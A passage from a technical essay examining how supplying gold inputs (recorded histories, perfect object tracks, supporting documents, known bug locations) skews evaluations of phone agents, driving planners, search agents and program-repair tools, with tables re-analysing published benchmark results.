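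Language models produced the step labels, and human experts checked a sample of them. The tasks excluded payments, orders and other actions that an agent can't undo, which is partly why u in the imitation-learning bound was small. An agent that issues refunds could have the same recovery rate and still do much more damage.

### Keeping the agent's own history

A live phone test is slow and hard to repeat exactly, because apps and their contents change. Semi-online evaluation is a compromise that uses recorded screens but keeps the agent's own history for as long as it follows the recorded route. For each task, it works like this:

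1. The agent receives the task, the recorded screen for the current step, and the history so far.
2. It proposes an action, often with some written reasoning.
3. If the action matches the reference, the evaluator adds the agent's own action and reasoning to the history and moves to the next recorded screen.
4. If it doesn't match, the evaluator applies a fallback, because there is no recording of the screen that the agent's action would have produced.

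*UI-S1* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) ends the task at the first action that doesn't match the reference. Its score averages partial credit, the share of steps completed by then, with the share of tasks completed in full. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead replaces the wrong action in the history with the reference action and continues to the end.

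The agent that chose 7 for its alarm would get credit for three steps out of six in the test by Lu and colleagues, because its error at the fourth step ends the task. In the version by Qu and colleagues, it would get five out of six, the same as with a gold history, and its context would differ from that history only by including its own reasoning for the steps it got right. Neither version leaves a wrong action in the history, so neither measures how an agent handles its own errors. Neither can give credit for a valid alternative route, and tests of driving planners on recorded drives have the same limit.

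Keeping the agent's correct steps in its own words improves performance. Qu and colleagues compared eight models on five collections of recorded tasks, and all eight scored higher with their own history than with the gold one, by 0.05 to 3.7 points. In a further experiment with the model GUI-Owl-7B, accuracy rose with the share of the history that came from the model, and its own steps helped most when they were recent.

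#### How well the tests predict live success

Both groups compared their test scores with success on AndroidWorld, a set of 116 live phone tasks. They used R², the share of the variation in live success that can be predicted from the test scores with a straight line. A value of 1 means every model lies on the line.

Lu and colleagues report an R² of 0.934 between scores on their semi-online test and AndroidWorld scores, compared with 0.470 for the gold-history test AndroidControl-High. They don't state in their text how many models these figures rest on. Their results table gives both semi-online and AndroidWorld scores for eleven entries, and a line fitted to all eleven has an R² of only about 0.57. For the nine entries that also have an AndroidControl-High score, R² is about 0.71 for the semi-online test and 0.50 for the gold-history test.

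The semi-online test is still ahead, but by much less. Five of the nine entries are versions of one model that Lu and colleagues trained themselves, and AndroidWorld scores are noisy. The untrained version of that model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 22.0% or 14.9% depending on the prompt.

The rankings also clearly reverse in their tables. The table below gives, in percent, step accuracy for the gold-history test, the combined score for the semi-online test and task success for AndroidWorld. The last three rows are versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B after different kinds of training.

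| Agent | Gold history | Semi-online | AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 69.2 | 13.9 | 16.4 |
| UI-S1-7B | 68.2 | 24.4 | 34.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 56.1 | 13.2 | 21.7 |
| Reinforcement learning with gold histories | 59.0 | 14.4 | 15.7 |
| Reinforcement learning with own histories | 66.8 | 23.3 | 30.4 |

AgentCPM-GUI-8B scores slightly higher than UI-S1-7B with gold histories, and on a second gold-history test, GUI Odyssey, it leads 75.0% to 59.5%. On live phones, however, it completes fewer than half as many tasks as UI-S1-7B. The semi-online test also ranks UI-S1-7B higher, but UI-S1-7B's training used a similar procedure, which may have helped it on that test in particular.

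Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with gold histories also swap ranks in live testing, and here the semi-online test puts them in the wrong order too. The live difference is 6 points, or about seven tasks, so it could be due to chance.

The last two rows suggest that the history also matters in training. Reinforcement learning with gold histories barely improved the untrained model's AndroidWorld score of 14.9%, while reinforcement learning with the model's own histories doubled it. When the model's action didn't match the expert's, the new method put the expert's action in the history and continued, much like Qu and colleagues' fallback for testing. The new method also rewarded each action for the success of later ones, so the histories weren't the only change. When Lu and colleagues removed that reward, average progress through the recorded tasks fell from 27.9% to 22.2%.

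The 2026 correlations are weaker. With six models, Qu and colleagues found an R² of 0.624 for their semi-online test and 0.482 for the gold-history test. The gold-history test ranked one of these models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B (56.68%), above another, Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking (54.52%), but on AndroidWorld the first completed 13.0% of tasks and the second completed 52.0%. The semi-online test ranked the two correctly, at 55.93% and 57.66%, but the gap of less than 2 points doesn't reflect the fourfold difference in their AndroidWorld success rates.

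Even that correction is doubtful. The 57.66% comes from the data used for the correlation, but the main results of Qu and colleagues list the same model at 54.84%. With the lower figure, R² would drop to about 0.54, and the two tests would rank all six models in the same order. The comparison also depends heavily on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Without that model, and with the other model kept at 57.66%, R² is about 0.65 for the semi-online test and 0.67 for the gold-history test.

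We can't tell from the 0.934 and the 0.624 which fallback is better, because the two groups tested different models on different recorded tasks. Running both fallbacks on the same models would settle this, with no new phone tests for models that already have AndroidWorld scores. Qu and colleagues describe their test as an approximation, not a substitute for live evaluation. A developer can use a semi-online test to drop agents that fail early on recorded tasks, but should run the remaining candidates on live phones before choosing between them, because each correlation is based on so few models.

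## Driving planners scored on recorded drives and in simulation

A driving planner chooses a car's path and speed for the next few seconds. It usually works from the output of a perception component, which locates lanes, vehicles and pedestrians, and a forecaster, which predicts where those vehicles and pedestrians will move.

In an open-loop driving test, the planner receives a recorded scene and the human driver's motion up to that moment, and it proposes a trajectory. The usual score is the average distance in metres between the proposed positions and the ones the human's car reached. The next decision starts from the human's recorded position, as in the gold-history tests of phone agents.

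In a closed-loop test, a simulator moves the car along the planner's own trajectory, so small errors can accumulate. Some simulators also let other vehicles respond. *NuPlan* (2021), which proposed the benchmark of that name, gives overtaking as an example of why this matters. Whether a driver should finish overtaking or drop back depends on what the other cars do, and a recording contains only their reactions to the human driver.

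A closed-loop test can still supply gold information. The main driving tests differ in three ways:

| Test | Source of objects and lanes | Car's motion before each decision | Other traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | System's own perception, from recorded sensor data | Human driver's | Recorded |
| nuPlan, open loop | Gold | Human driver's | Recorded |
| nuPlan, closed loop, non-reactive | Gold | Planner's own | Recorded |
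| nuPlan, closed loop, reactive | Gold | Planner's own | Responds, by simple rules |
| NAVSIM | System's own perception, from recorded sensor data | Human driver's | Recorded |
| Bench2Drive | System's own perception, from simulated sensor data | Planner's own | Responds |

Even nuPlan's closed-loop score is a gold-input score when used to judge a complete driving system, because the simulator gives the planner a perfect map and the true position of every vehicle.

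### Twice the score for the same driving

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared planners on 1,118 nuPlan situations of 15 seconds each. All scores run from 0 to 100. The open-loop score depends on errors in position and heading over the next eight seconds. The closed-loop score combines progress, comfort, speed and distance from a collision, and is usually zero for any situation where the car causes a crash.

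| Planner | Method | Open loop | Closed loop, recorded traffic | Closed loop, responding traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| IDM | Rules | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules, then learned | 84 | 93 | 92 |

Every purely learned planner scored lower in closed loop than the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula more than twenty years old that follows the centre of a lane and keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. PDM-Open had the best open-loop score, although its only inputs are the car's own motion and the centre line of its route, with no information about other vehicles. For the first six planners, the rank correlation between the open-loop score and the closed-loop score with responding traffic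 is about −0.77, so planners that matched the human driver more closely tended to drive worse.

In one situation, IDM drives safely but gets a low open-loop score because it picks a different lane from the human driver's. PDM-Open predicts the human's lane correctly, but in simulation its small errors accumulate until the car leaves the road.

nuPlan's simulator uses only the first two seconds of each plan to steer the car, while the open-loop score covers eight. Dauner and colleagues therefore kept the first two seconds of PDM-Closed's plan and let a learned network adjust the rest. This raised the open-loop score from 42 to 84 without changing how the car drove. When the network could also adjust the first two seconds, the open-loop score rose to 87, but the closed-loop score in traffic that responds to the car fell from 92 to 58.

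A preliminary version of this hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan challenge, which ranked 25 teams by the average of the three scores. Dauner and colleagues list five leaderboard entries. The one with the highest open-loop score, 88, came third of the five in closed loop, though it still scored 85 with recorded traffic and 82 with responding traffic. Open-loop and closed-loop results conflicted much more for the organisers' two baselines. Urban Driver beat IDM by 86 to 29 in open loop, but IDM beat Urban Driver in closed loop, by 75 to 70 with recorded traffic and by 72 to 68 with responding traffic.

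### The shortcut through the car's own motion

nuScenes, an older collection of recorded drives, became a common test for systems that plan directly from camera images. Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, built a simple network that used no camera or laser data at all, only measurements such as the car's speed and past trajectory. It reduced the average distance error by about 20%.

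Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, objected that a human driver had produced that past trajectory and that none of the rival systems used it. They removed it from the inputs, keeping the car's speed, acceleration and yaw angle, plus a command such as "turn left". They compared the resulting model, Ego-MLP, with two camera-based systems, UniAD and VAD. They also added a measure of how often the planned path crosses the edge of the road.

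| Planner | Distance error, m | Collisions, % | Road-edge crossings, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 |
| VAD, cameras and the car's motion | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| UniAD, cameras and the car's motion | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.59 |
| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 | 1.08 | 8.62 |
| UniAD, cameras only | 1.03 | 0.77 | 1.93 |
| VAD, cameras only | 1.25 | 1.09 | 3.82 |

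Continuing straight ahead gives a lower distance error than both camera-only systems, partly because 73.9% of the nuScenes data is straight driving. The car's recorded motion is also partly a gold history. If the human driver has begun to brake for a pedestrian, a planner that has not detected the pedestrian can still infer part of the right answer from the deceleration. Speed is a legitimate input because a working car can measure it, but when the planner is driving, that speed results from its own earlier decisions and not from a human's.

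Li, Yu and colleagues tested how much VAD depended on each input. Replacing the camera feed with blank images cut its object-detection score from 45.5 to 0 but raised its distance error only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. Halving the speed reading it received raised the error to 3.19 metres. The blank images also raised the collision rate from 0.33% to 0.54% and road-edge crossings from 2.47% to 3.71%, so the researchers' description of planning as largely unaffected is true only of the distance error.

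Such a test can also mislead a developer about which components to keep. When Li, Yu and colleagues added a map component to a simple camera-based planner, its average distance error rose from 0.55 to 0.96 metres and its collision rate from 0.59% to 0.89%. But the collision rate in turns fell from 2.25% to 0.78%. The averages hide this benefit because turns make up only 13% of the test scenes. A better collision rate can also hide harm. UniAD's optional last step, which shifts the path away from other vehicles, lowered the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51%, but road-edge crossings rose from 1.72% to 7.83%.

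The measure of road-edge crossings has a weakness too, because a planner can lower its crossing rate by barely moving. When VAD received a speed of zero, it planned to stay almost where it was, and its crossing rate was half the normal rate.

*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) defends open-loop testing, arguing that the problem is the choice of test data and measures, and that fast tests speed up development. Its system improved on earlier ones in both open and closed loop. Better data would help with the excess of straight roads, but the test would still return the car to the human's position after every decision. In *WorkIng*, for example, Xie, Rößle and colleagues (2026) recorded much harder driving, through motorway construction sites, but still scored planners by distance error and collisions over at most two seconds of a recorded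 drive.

### NAVSIM scores and Bench2Drive scores

NAVSIM keeps the recorded drives but replaces distance from the human's path with a check of what the planned path would lead to. The planner proposes four seconds of driving, and the evaluator works out whether the car would hit something or leave the road while the other traffic moves as recorded. The score is

NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 2 × C + 5 × EP) / 12.

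NC measures whether the planner avoids causing a collision, and DAC measures whether it stays on the drivable area. Failing either can reduce the whole score to zero. TTC measures the time left before a possible collision, C measures comfort, and EP measures progress along the route.

Bench2Drive runs the planner in closed loop on 220 short routes in CARLA, a driving simulator. The driving score for each route is the percentage completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each offence, such as 0.60 for hitting a vehicle or 0.70 for running a red light.

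Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, used published results to test how well open-loop scores predict the Bench2Drive score. For distance error, they report a rank correlation of −0.36 across seven systems, which was not statistically significant. A perfect predictor would reach −1, since a lower error is better. However, the seven pairs of figures they print give a correlation of about −0.14. Without TCP, which has by far the largest error and the lowest driving score, the correlation is about +0.37, which would mean that planners further from the human's path tended to drive better.

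The NAVSIM score did far better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. The two correlations come from mostly different systems, but both sets include UniAD, Hydra-MDP and Hydra-NeXt. NAVSIM ranks these three in the same order as Bench2Drive, while distance error ranks them in reverse.

Of the 28 pairs among the eight systems, 25 are in the same order in NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. Two of the three exceptions involve SafeDrive, which came third in NAVSIM but fifth in Bench2Drive, behind VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt.

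| System | NC | DAC | TTC | EP | NAVSIM score | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDrive | 99.5 | 99.0 | 97.2 | 84.3 | 91.6 | 66.77 |
| VADv2 | 98.3 | 97.4 | 95.7 | 82.3 | 89.3 | 76.15 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 98.1 | 97.7 | 94.6 | 81.8 | 88.6 | 73.86 |

Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's fall to excessive caution, saying it loses points in Bench2Drive by driving too slowly and running out of time. Their evaluation doesn't support this well. They used a version of the Bench2Drive rules that leaves slow driving out of the driving score and relaxes the time limit. SafeDrive also made more progress in NAVSIM than either of the systems that overtook it. Wang and colleagues contrast its progress with SparseDriveV2's 88.6, but SparseDriveV2 was already ahead of SafeDrive in NAVSIM, so the comparison can't explain why the order changed.

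SafeDrive beats both systems on all four measures in the table, and comfort was nearly perfect for all of them, so no reweighting of these measures could put SafeDrive behind. Its lower driving score must come either from something NAVSIM doesn't measure, such as how the planner handles its own deviations or traffic that responds to it, or from chance. Wang and colleagues note that the same model's driving score can vary by about 5 points between runs, and most of the published scores come from a single run. If 5 points is the standard deviation of one run, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 7, and SafeDrive trails the two systems by only 7 and 9 points.

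The comparison covers only eight systems, which differ in sensors, training data and network size as well as in planning method. The correlation of 0.90 is also high in large part because the systems vary widely in ability, with driving scores from 46 to 89. Among the five systems with the highest NAVSIM scores, the rank correlation is 0.60. A developer could reasonably use NAVSIM to discard weak planners, but would have much less reason to trust it for choosing between two strong ones.

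### Updates that passed in open loop and drove worse

A company that retrains its planner on new recordings has to decide whether to replace the version already in its cars. In *Continual Drive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) simulated this decision with nuPlan data. They updated a learned planner, PlanTF, on seven groups of driving scenes in sequence. They ran each of four update methods three times, twice with the groups in one order but different random seeds, and once with the order reversed. The table gives the result of each run, with closed-loop scores from 0 to 1.

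| Version of PlanTF | Open-loop error, m | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting planner | 3.56 | 0.528 |
| All weights updated | 5.49, 4.78, 3.37 | 0.258, 0.289, 0.364 |
| Only small added layers updated | 4.84, 4.43, 3.25 | 0.378, 0.321, 0.454 |
| Added layers, with old examples mixed in | 3.03, 3.03, 3.06 | 0.454, 0.428, 0.482 |
| Added layers, with limits on how they can change | 4.21, 4.09, 3.36 | 0.406, 0.367, 0.510 |

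All 12 updated planners scored below the starting planner in closed loop. Six of them had a lower open-loop error than the starting planner, so a rule of releasing any update that reduces this error would release those six. Six planners also passed a second open-loop check, which measured errors up to eight seconds ahead on the scenes from the closed-loop test. In total, seven planners passed at least one of the two checks.

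The losses were statistically detectable for only three of those seven. The closed-loop score came from just 56 scenes, too few to detect a small change. But when the researchers then tested one run of each of the four updating methods on 630 scenes, all four again scored below the starting planner. Training on all seven groups at once also lowered open-loop error and worsened driving, so training on one group at a time can't be the whole cause.

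Yet open-loop error ranked the 12 updates quite well, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between open-loop and closed-loop improvement. This is consistent with the bad release decisions because the correlation compares the updated planners with one another, while a release test compares each of them with the starting planner. Subtracting 0.2 from every updated planner's closed-loop score would leave the correlation unchanged, even if it pushed them all below the starting planner.

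The table shows such a shift. One update had an open-loop error of 3.37 metres and a closed-loop score of 0.364, while the starting planner had a slightly larger error but a score of 0.528. The updated planner drove worse at about the same open-loop error, so the starting planner's error was the wrong threshold for judging the updates.

A stricter check, which required the 95% confidence interval to show an improvement, still passed two planners on distance error but none on a NAVSIM-style score. Open-loop testing worked better for the other planner in the study, Diffusion Planner. All 12 of its updates had a higher open-loop error than the starting version, so the simple rule would have blocked them all. None improved detectably in closed loop, and some had collapsed completely, which was clear from the open-loop error.

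Li, Mao and colleagues recommend open-loop tests for detecting such collapses and closed-loop tests for deciding on release. They trained the starting PlanTF themselves and it was not a strong driver, so the 6 out of 12 shouldn't be taken as a typical rate of false approvals. The result still shows that a good rank correlation isn't enough to justify a release rule.

### Forecasts made from perfect tracks

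Researchers usually test forecasters on gold tracks, which are correct records of where each vehicle has been over the last few seconds. A real tracker may lose a cyclist behind a van or swap the identities of two cars. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), a review of the field, calls for a benchmark that includes such detection and tracking errors, because these errors can affect the forecaster and the planner.

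Removing the gold tracks also makes forecasts harder to score, because distance error is only defined for road users that the system has found. A system that misses a cyclist has no forecast for that cyclist to score, and may get a better average than one that found the cyclist and predicted badly. In *Forecasting from LiDAR via Future Object Detection*, Peri, Luiten and colleagues (2022) forecast directly from laser data. They showed that simple baselines could exploit the standard forecasting measures in this setting, and proposed measures that score detection and forecasting together.

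A forecaster that is accurate on gold tracks may still do little to improve driving. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested forecasters with two planners and found that average error on recorded data was a poor guide to driving performance. Taken at face value, one of its comparisons implies that less accurate forecasts led to better driving. Error measured on only the best of several forecasts for each vehicle tracked driving performance more closely, but still weakly.

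A planner may need little forecasting. PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner with the best closed-loop score, assumes that all other road users will keep their current speed and direction. Without any forecast, its closed-loop score with responding traffic fell from 92 to 86 out of 100. A more accurate forecaster could add at most 8 points to the 92, and some of those points are lost for reasons unrelated to forecasting. Both scores come from tests with perfect perception in one simulator, so forecasting may matter more in heavier traffic. *Closing the Loop* (2025) uses a better design to measure the effect of forecasting. It runs several forecasters, including smaller versions of the same models, with different planners in closed loop.

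*DriveHierarchy* (2026) tested 15 vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on questions about recorded scenes and on driving in simulation. The rank correlation with driving was 0.66 for questions about a single image, 0.60 for questions that required combining several views or moments, and 0.42 for questions about what would happen next. ReasonDrive, the model that best predicted other road users' behavior, ranked 12th on the questions overall but fourth in driving. But nine of the 15 models hardly drove at all, so these correlations may not hold for competent planners.

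### Weighing perception errors by their effect on the plan

The standard scores for object detection treat a missed car in a distant car park much like a missed car in the lane ahead. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) proposes a measure called PKL (planning KL-divergence) that weights errors by what they do to the plan. It works in three steps:

1. A learned planner receives the true objects and assigns probabilities to the car's possible positions at several future moments.
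2. The same planner receives the detector's objects instead and assigns a new set of probabilities.
3. The evaluator computes the KL divergence between the two sets, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and adds the results over the future moments.

A perfect detector scores 0. Suppose a pedestrian is crossing and the planner, given the true objects, assigns a 90% chance to stopping and 10% to driving on. If the detector misses the pedestrian and the chances become 10% and 90%, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9), or about 1.76. If the detector misses only a parked car and the chances become 88% and 12%, the divergence is about 0.002. An ordinary detection score counts each error as one missed object.

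PKL measures how much the plan changes when real inputs replace gold ones, one scene at a time and without running the car. It doesn't measure whether the plan gets worse, so swerving left around an obstacle instead of right could give a large divergence even if both were safe. The result also depends on the planner, and PKL's planner was trained only on true objects. As with the knee x-ray system, a planner trained on its detector's actual output might react quite differently to the same errors.

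A detector can also make a serious mistake without changing the plan. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) describes a scene where the detector reported nonexistent objects close to the car. The car's behavior barely changed, so PKL was close to zero, but the false detections greatly changed the costs the planner assigned to its options. The paper proposes a measure that compares those costs, and this measure flagged the error. In a slightly different scene, the same false detections might have made the car brake hard.

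### What the simulators get wrong

In nuPlan's non-reactive mode, other vehicles repeat their recorded movements no matter what the tested car does. If the tested car brakes earlier than the human driver did, the car behind may drive into it. In the reactive mode, Dauner and colleagues found the traffic unrealistically passive, with every vehicle keeping strictly to the centre of its lane. When the tested car got ahead of where the human driver had been, objects could suddenly appear in front of it.

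The human driver's recorded path scored 94 when replayed with recorded traffic but only 80 with responding traffic. The simulator's imperfect steering explains some of the lost points in both modes. The further drop probably arises because the human was driving in traffic that behaved differently. PDM-Closed's score of 92 with responding traffic is therefore no evidence that it drives better than a person.

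The simulated traffic may also favor some planners. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), a later paper on nuPlan, warns that IDM may have an unfair advantage in the reactive mode because a similar model controls the other vehicles. The scores compiled by Dauner and colleagues suggest this advantage is small. IDM's lead over PlanCNN, the best purely learned planner, was 5 points with IDM traffic and 3 with recorded traffic.

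PDM-Closed had a different advantage. It simulates 15 candidate paths with the same vehicle model as the test, then chooses among them with a scoring function that closely resembles nuPlan's own. It never changes lanes, because attempts to do so often led to collisions and heavy penalties. It was still by far the best planner in the comparison, so nuPlan's closed-loop score evidently puts little weight on lane changing, an ability every driver needs.

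Bench2Drive tests perception, but on computer-generated images of CARLA's towns, and a detector may make different mistakes on a real street. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recommends that claims about a planner rest on at least one test with real recordings and one with traffic that responds to the car. Together these cover real images and the planner's own mistakes, but neither test shows what happens when a real camera misses a pedestrian because the planner has put the car somewhere the human driver never went.

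## Supplying the right document, code location or hint

In some tasks, finding the right information is most of the work, unlike in driving, where a planner that receives a perfect list of nearby vehicles still has to drive. *From Finding to Fixing* (Shi, Yang and Chen, 2026) cites research in which programmers spent more than half of their debugging time looking for the fault. If the evaluator supplies the fault's location, the test skips a search that the system might have failed and covers only what it does afterward. Upstream errors can be so common in these tasks that the gold gap is larger than the end-to-end score.

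### One question, with and without the search

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that lets researchers test searching and reading separately. It has 830 difficult questions and a fixed collection of 100,195 web documents. Annotators marked the documents that support each answer, on average 6.1 per question, of which 2.9 contain the answer itself.

One of their examples is a question about how many publications an author has. The answer is 7, and the right document is the author's web page, which lists the papers but doesn't give the total. Suppose the question identifies the author only by five clues, such as a prize and a former employer.

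With gold documents, the model receives the author's page and the pages that confirm the clues. It has to connect them and count to seven.

In a single search, a retrieval program uses the whole question as its query and returns five documents. BM25, an older method that matches words, finds 1.2% of the supporting documents, while Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a neural network that compares meanings, finds 14.5%. The model would usually have no list of papers to count.

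An agent that runs its own searches can start with the prize, check where the winners used to work, and then search for the right person by name. It can also choose someone who fits only four of the five clues, count that person's papers correctly, and still give the wrong answer.

A test with only gold documents can't catch this last mistake, because it contains no pages about the wrong person, while real search results contain many such pages. To reproduce this, Chen, Ma and colleagues had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries, ran those through Google, and added the resulting pages to the collection as distractors, about 76 per question.

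With all the supporting documents in its prompt, gpt-4.1 answered 93.49% of the questions. When it had to search with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, it answered 35.42%. The open model Qwen3-32B fell from 83.25% to 10.36%. gpt-4.1 did better in both settings, but it answered only about an eighth more questions than Qwen3-32B when the documents were supplied, and more than three times as many when the models had to search. Qwen3-32B searched less than once per question on average, despite instructions to use the search tool.

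Search explains only part of the drop, because in the search tests the models saw only the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each result. When they could also open full documents, gpt-4.1's score rose to 43.61% and Qwen3-32B's to 11.69%. In the gold test, 50 of Qwen3-32B's errors occurred because the documents didn't fit into its input, so the gap between the two models in reading ability may be smaller than the gap in their scores.

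A model might also remember an answer from its training and not need the documents. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) describes a test for this that removes every supporting document from the collection and leaves the distractors. An agent that still answers correctly must be relying on memory or luck.

The need for gold documents also affects which questions are in the test. Chen, Ma and colleagues dropped about a third of the 1,266 questions in the original BrowseComp benchmark, mostly because they couldn't collect or confirm complete evidence. Questions that require the hardest searches are probably overrepresented among those dropped.

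### A better search tool changed the order

Chen, Ma and colleagues ran the gold test on only two models but ran ten models with both search tools in their main comparison. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Searching with BM25 | Searching with Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Gold documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 | – |
| o3 | 49.3 | 63.5 | – |
| gpt-oss-120B | 28.7 | 42.9 | – |
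| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0 | 28.7 | – |
| Opus 4 | 15.5 | 36.1 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5 | 33.0 | – |
| gpt-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 | 93.5 |
| Sonnet 4 | 14.3 | 36.8 | – |
| Search-R1 | 3.9 | 10.4 | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5 | 10.4 | 83.3 |

Every model scored higher with the neural tool than with BM25, and the top three kept their ranks. Below them, Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from fourth to eighth and Sonnet 4 rose from eighth to fourth. Gemini led Sonnet by 4.7 points with BM25 and trailed it by 8.1 with the neural tool. With 830 questions, both differences are more than two standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

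With BM25, Gemini found 23% of the supporting documents and Sonnet found 21%. With the neural search tool, Gemini found 35% and Sonnet found 47%. Gemini ran about six searches per question, the fewest of the commercial models, which may have limited how much a better tool could help it. A developer who compared the two models using BM25 and then switched to the neural tool would have chosen Gemini, even though Sonnet found more of the documents with that tool.

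This reversal occurred between two realistic conditions, so it doesn't show how the same models would have ranked with gold documents. With gold documents, gpt-4.1 scored above 93%, which leaves stronger models little room to differ. In the search tests, the stronger models' scores ranged up to 70%.

These models are old, but the benchmark is still in use. *CORE* (2026) tests search agents on all 830 questions, and on two other collections. These address a weakness of the original collection, whose documents were gathered specifically for these questions. One is a snapshot of about 6 million Wikipedia articles, and the other is a web collection built independently of the benchmark. Collection size does matter somewhat, since Qwen3-32B's score with the neural tool fell from 10.36% to 7.11% when Chen, Ma and colleagues added more than 9 million other documents.

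### Repair tools that knew where the bug was

Program repair tools try to write a patch, a code change that makes a program pass a test it was failing. They usually rank the lines of code by how likely each is to contain the bug, a step called fault localization, then change them one at a time and rerun the tests. *You Cannot Fix What You Cannot Find!* (Liu, Koyuncu and colleagues, 2018) examined what information 14 of these tools had about the location of each bug. All 14 had published results on Defects4J, which then contained 395 real bugs from Java programs.

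At least eleven of the tools ranked lines with a formula called Ochiai. If F tests fail in total, and f failing tests and p passing tests run a certain line, then

suspiciousness = f / √((f + p) × F).

Suppose two tests fail and both run the line. If two passing tests also run it, its score is 2 / √(4 × 2), or about 0.71. If 30 passing tests run it instead, the score falls to 0.25, because most tests that run the line pass.

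In the most common setup, this technique listed a faulty line for 263 of the 395 bugs but ranked one first for only 45. Some tools had more help. HDRepair's developers assumed that the faulty method, the named block of code that contains the bug, was already known. SimFix used a newer version of the localization software, which could locate 321 bugs. ssFix first tried the lines listed in the program's crash report. For several other tools, Liu, Koyuncu and colleagues couldn't establish what the developers had supplied. Researchers nevertheless ranked the tools by how many bugs they fixed.

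Liu, Koyuncu and colleagues recounted the correct fixes, including only the 263 bugs that the common setup could locate. SimFix stayed first, though its count fell from 34 to 28. FixMiner kept all 25 of its fixes and overtook ELIXIR, which fell from 26 to 20. HDRepair fell from 6 to 4, behind two tools that stayed at 5. No other pair of tools changed places. But the recount used the old results, so HDRepair still benefited from being given the faulty method for the bugs that remained.

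They measured the effect of this knowledge more directly with their own tool, kPAR, which they ran with four levels of information.

| What kPAR knew about the location | Bugs with a patch that passed all tests | Bugs fixed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The usual ranking of lines | 49 | 18 |
| The faulty file | 48 | 22 |
| The faulty method | 49 | 23 |
| The faulty lines | 55 | 36 |

By the published counts, kPAR would have ranked first among the 15 tools with the 36 bugs it fixed correctly when given the faulty lines, and joint eighth with the 18 it fixed without them. Knowing the lines doubled the number of correct fixes, but only six more bugs got a patch that passed the tests. Part of the reason is that kPAR stops at the first passing patch. Without the location, it sometimes changed a line that wasn't faulty in a way that passed the tests, so it never reached the real fault.

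Liu, Koyuncu and colleagues recommended one test that supplies the bug's location, to compare methods of writing patches, and another that covers the whole repair process without supplying it. According to *Exploring Generalizable Automated Program Repair with Large Language Models* (2025), most evaluations of neural repair tools follow the first recommendation and assume perfect localization.

More recent tools still perform considerably worse when they have to work with a real ranking. *DebugRepair* (2026) reports that its tool kept 73.2% of its correct fixes on Defects4J with GPT-3.5 and 76.3% with DeepSeek-V3. The drop did not change which model scored higher.

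In *Rethinking Automated Program Repair* (2026), Liu, Bigdeli and colleagues found a bigger effect on a comparison of two tools, CodeCorrector and ChatRepair. They ran both with the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 on 640 bugs from programming contests.

| Location supplied | Fixed by CodeCorrector | Fixed by ChatRepair |
|---|---|---|
| The faulty lines | 295 | 292 |
| The surrounding block of code | 179 | 237 |
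| None | 112 | 205 |

The tools perform about equally well when they are given the buggy lines, but ChatRepair fixes almost twice as many bugs without them. Calling this a reversal would be an exaggeration, because the lead with the lines given was only three bugs out of 640.

Both tools had ten attempts at any bug they hadn't yet fixed. ChatRepair made more attempts in total because it kept going after its first passing patch, while CodeCorrector stopped there. Those additional attempts don't explain its lead, since the bug was already fixed. The gap also appears when only first attempts are counted. With the lines marked, CodeCorrector fixed 191 bugs and ChatRepair fixed 194. With no location, they fixed 80 and 128.

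The location made the most difference for the simplest bugs. Removing the location cut the odds of fixing a bug with a single faulty line by about two-thirds. For the bugs that required the most kinds of edits, the odds fell by less than half, and the change wasn't statistically significant. When a bug needs only one small edit, knowing where to make it may be most of the solution.

### From gold files to agents that search

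*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which became the best-known test of coding models, originally had a gold condition too. It contains 2,294 problems users had reported in 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model had to write a patch that passed the project's tests. The projects average about 3,000 files, far more than a model could read at once, so the evaluators had to choose which files to show it.

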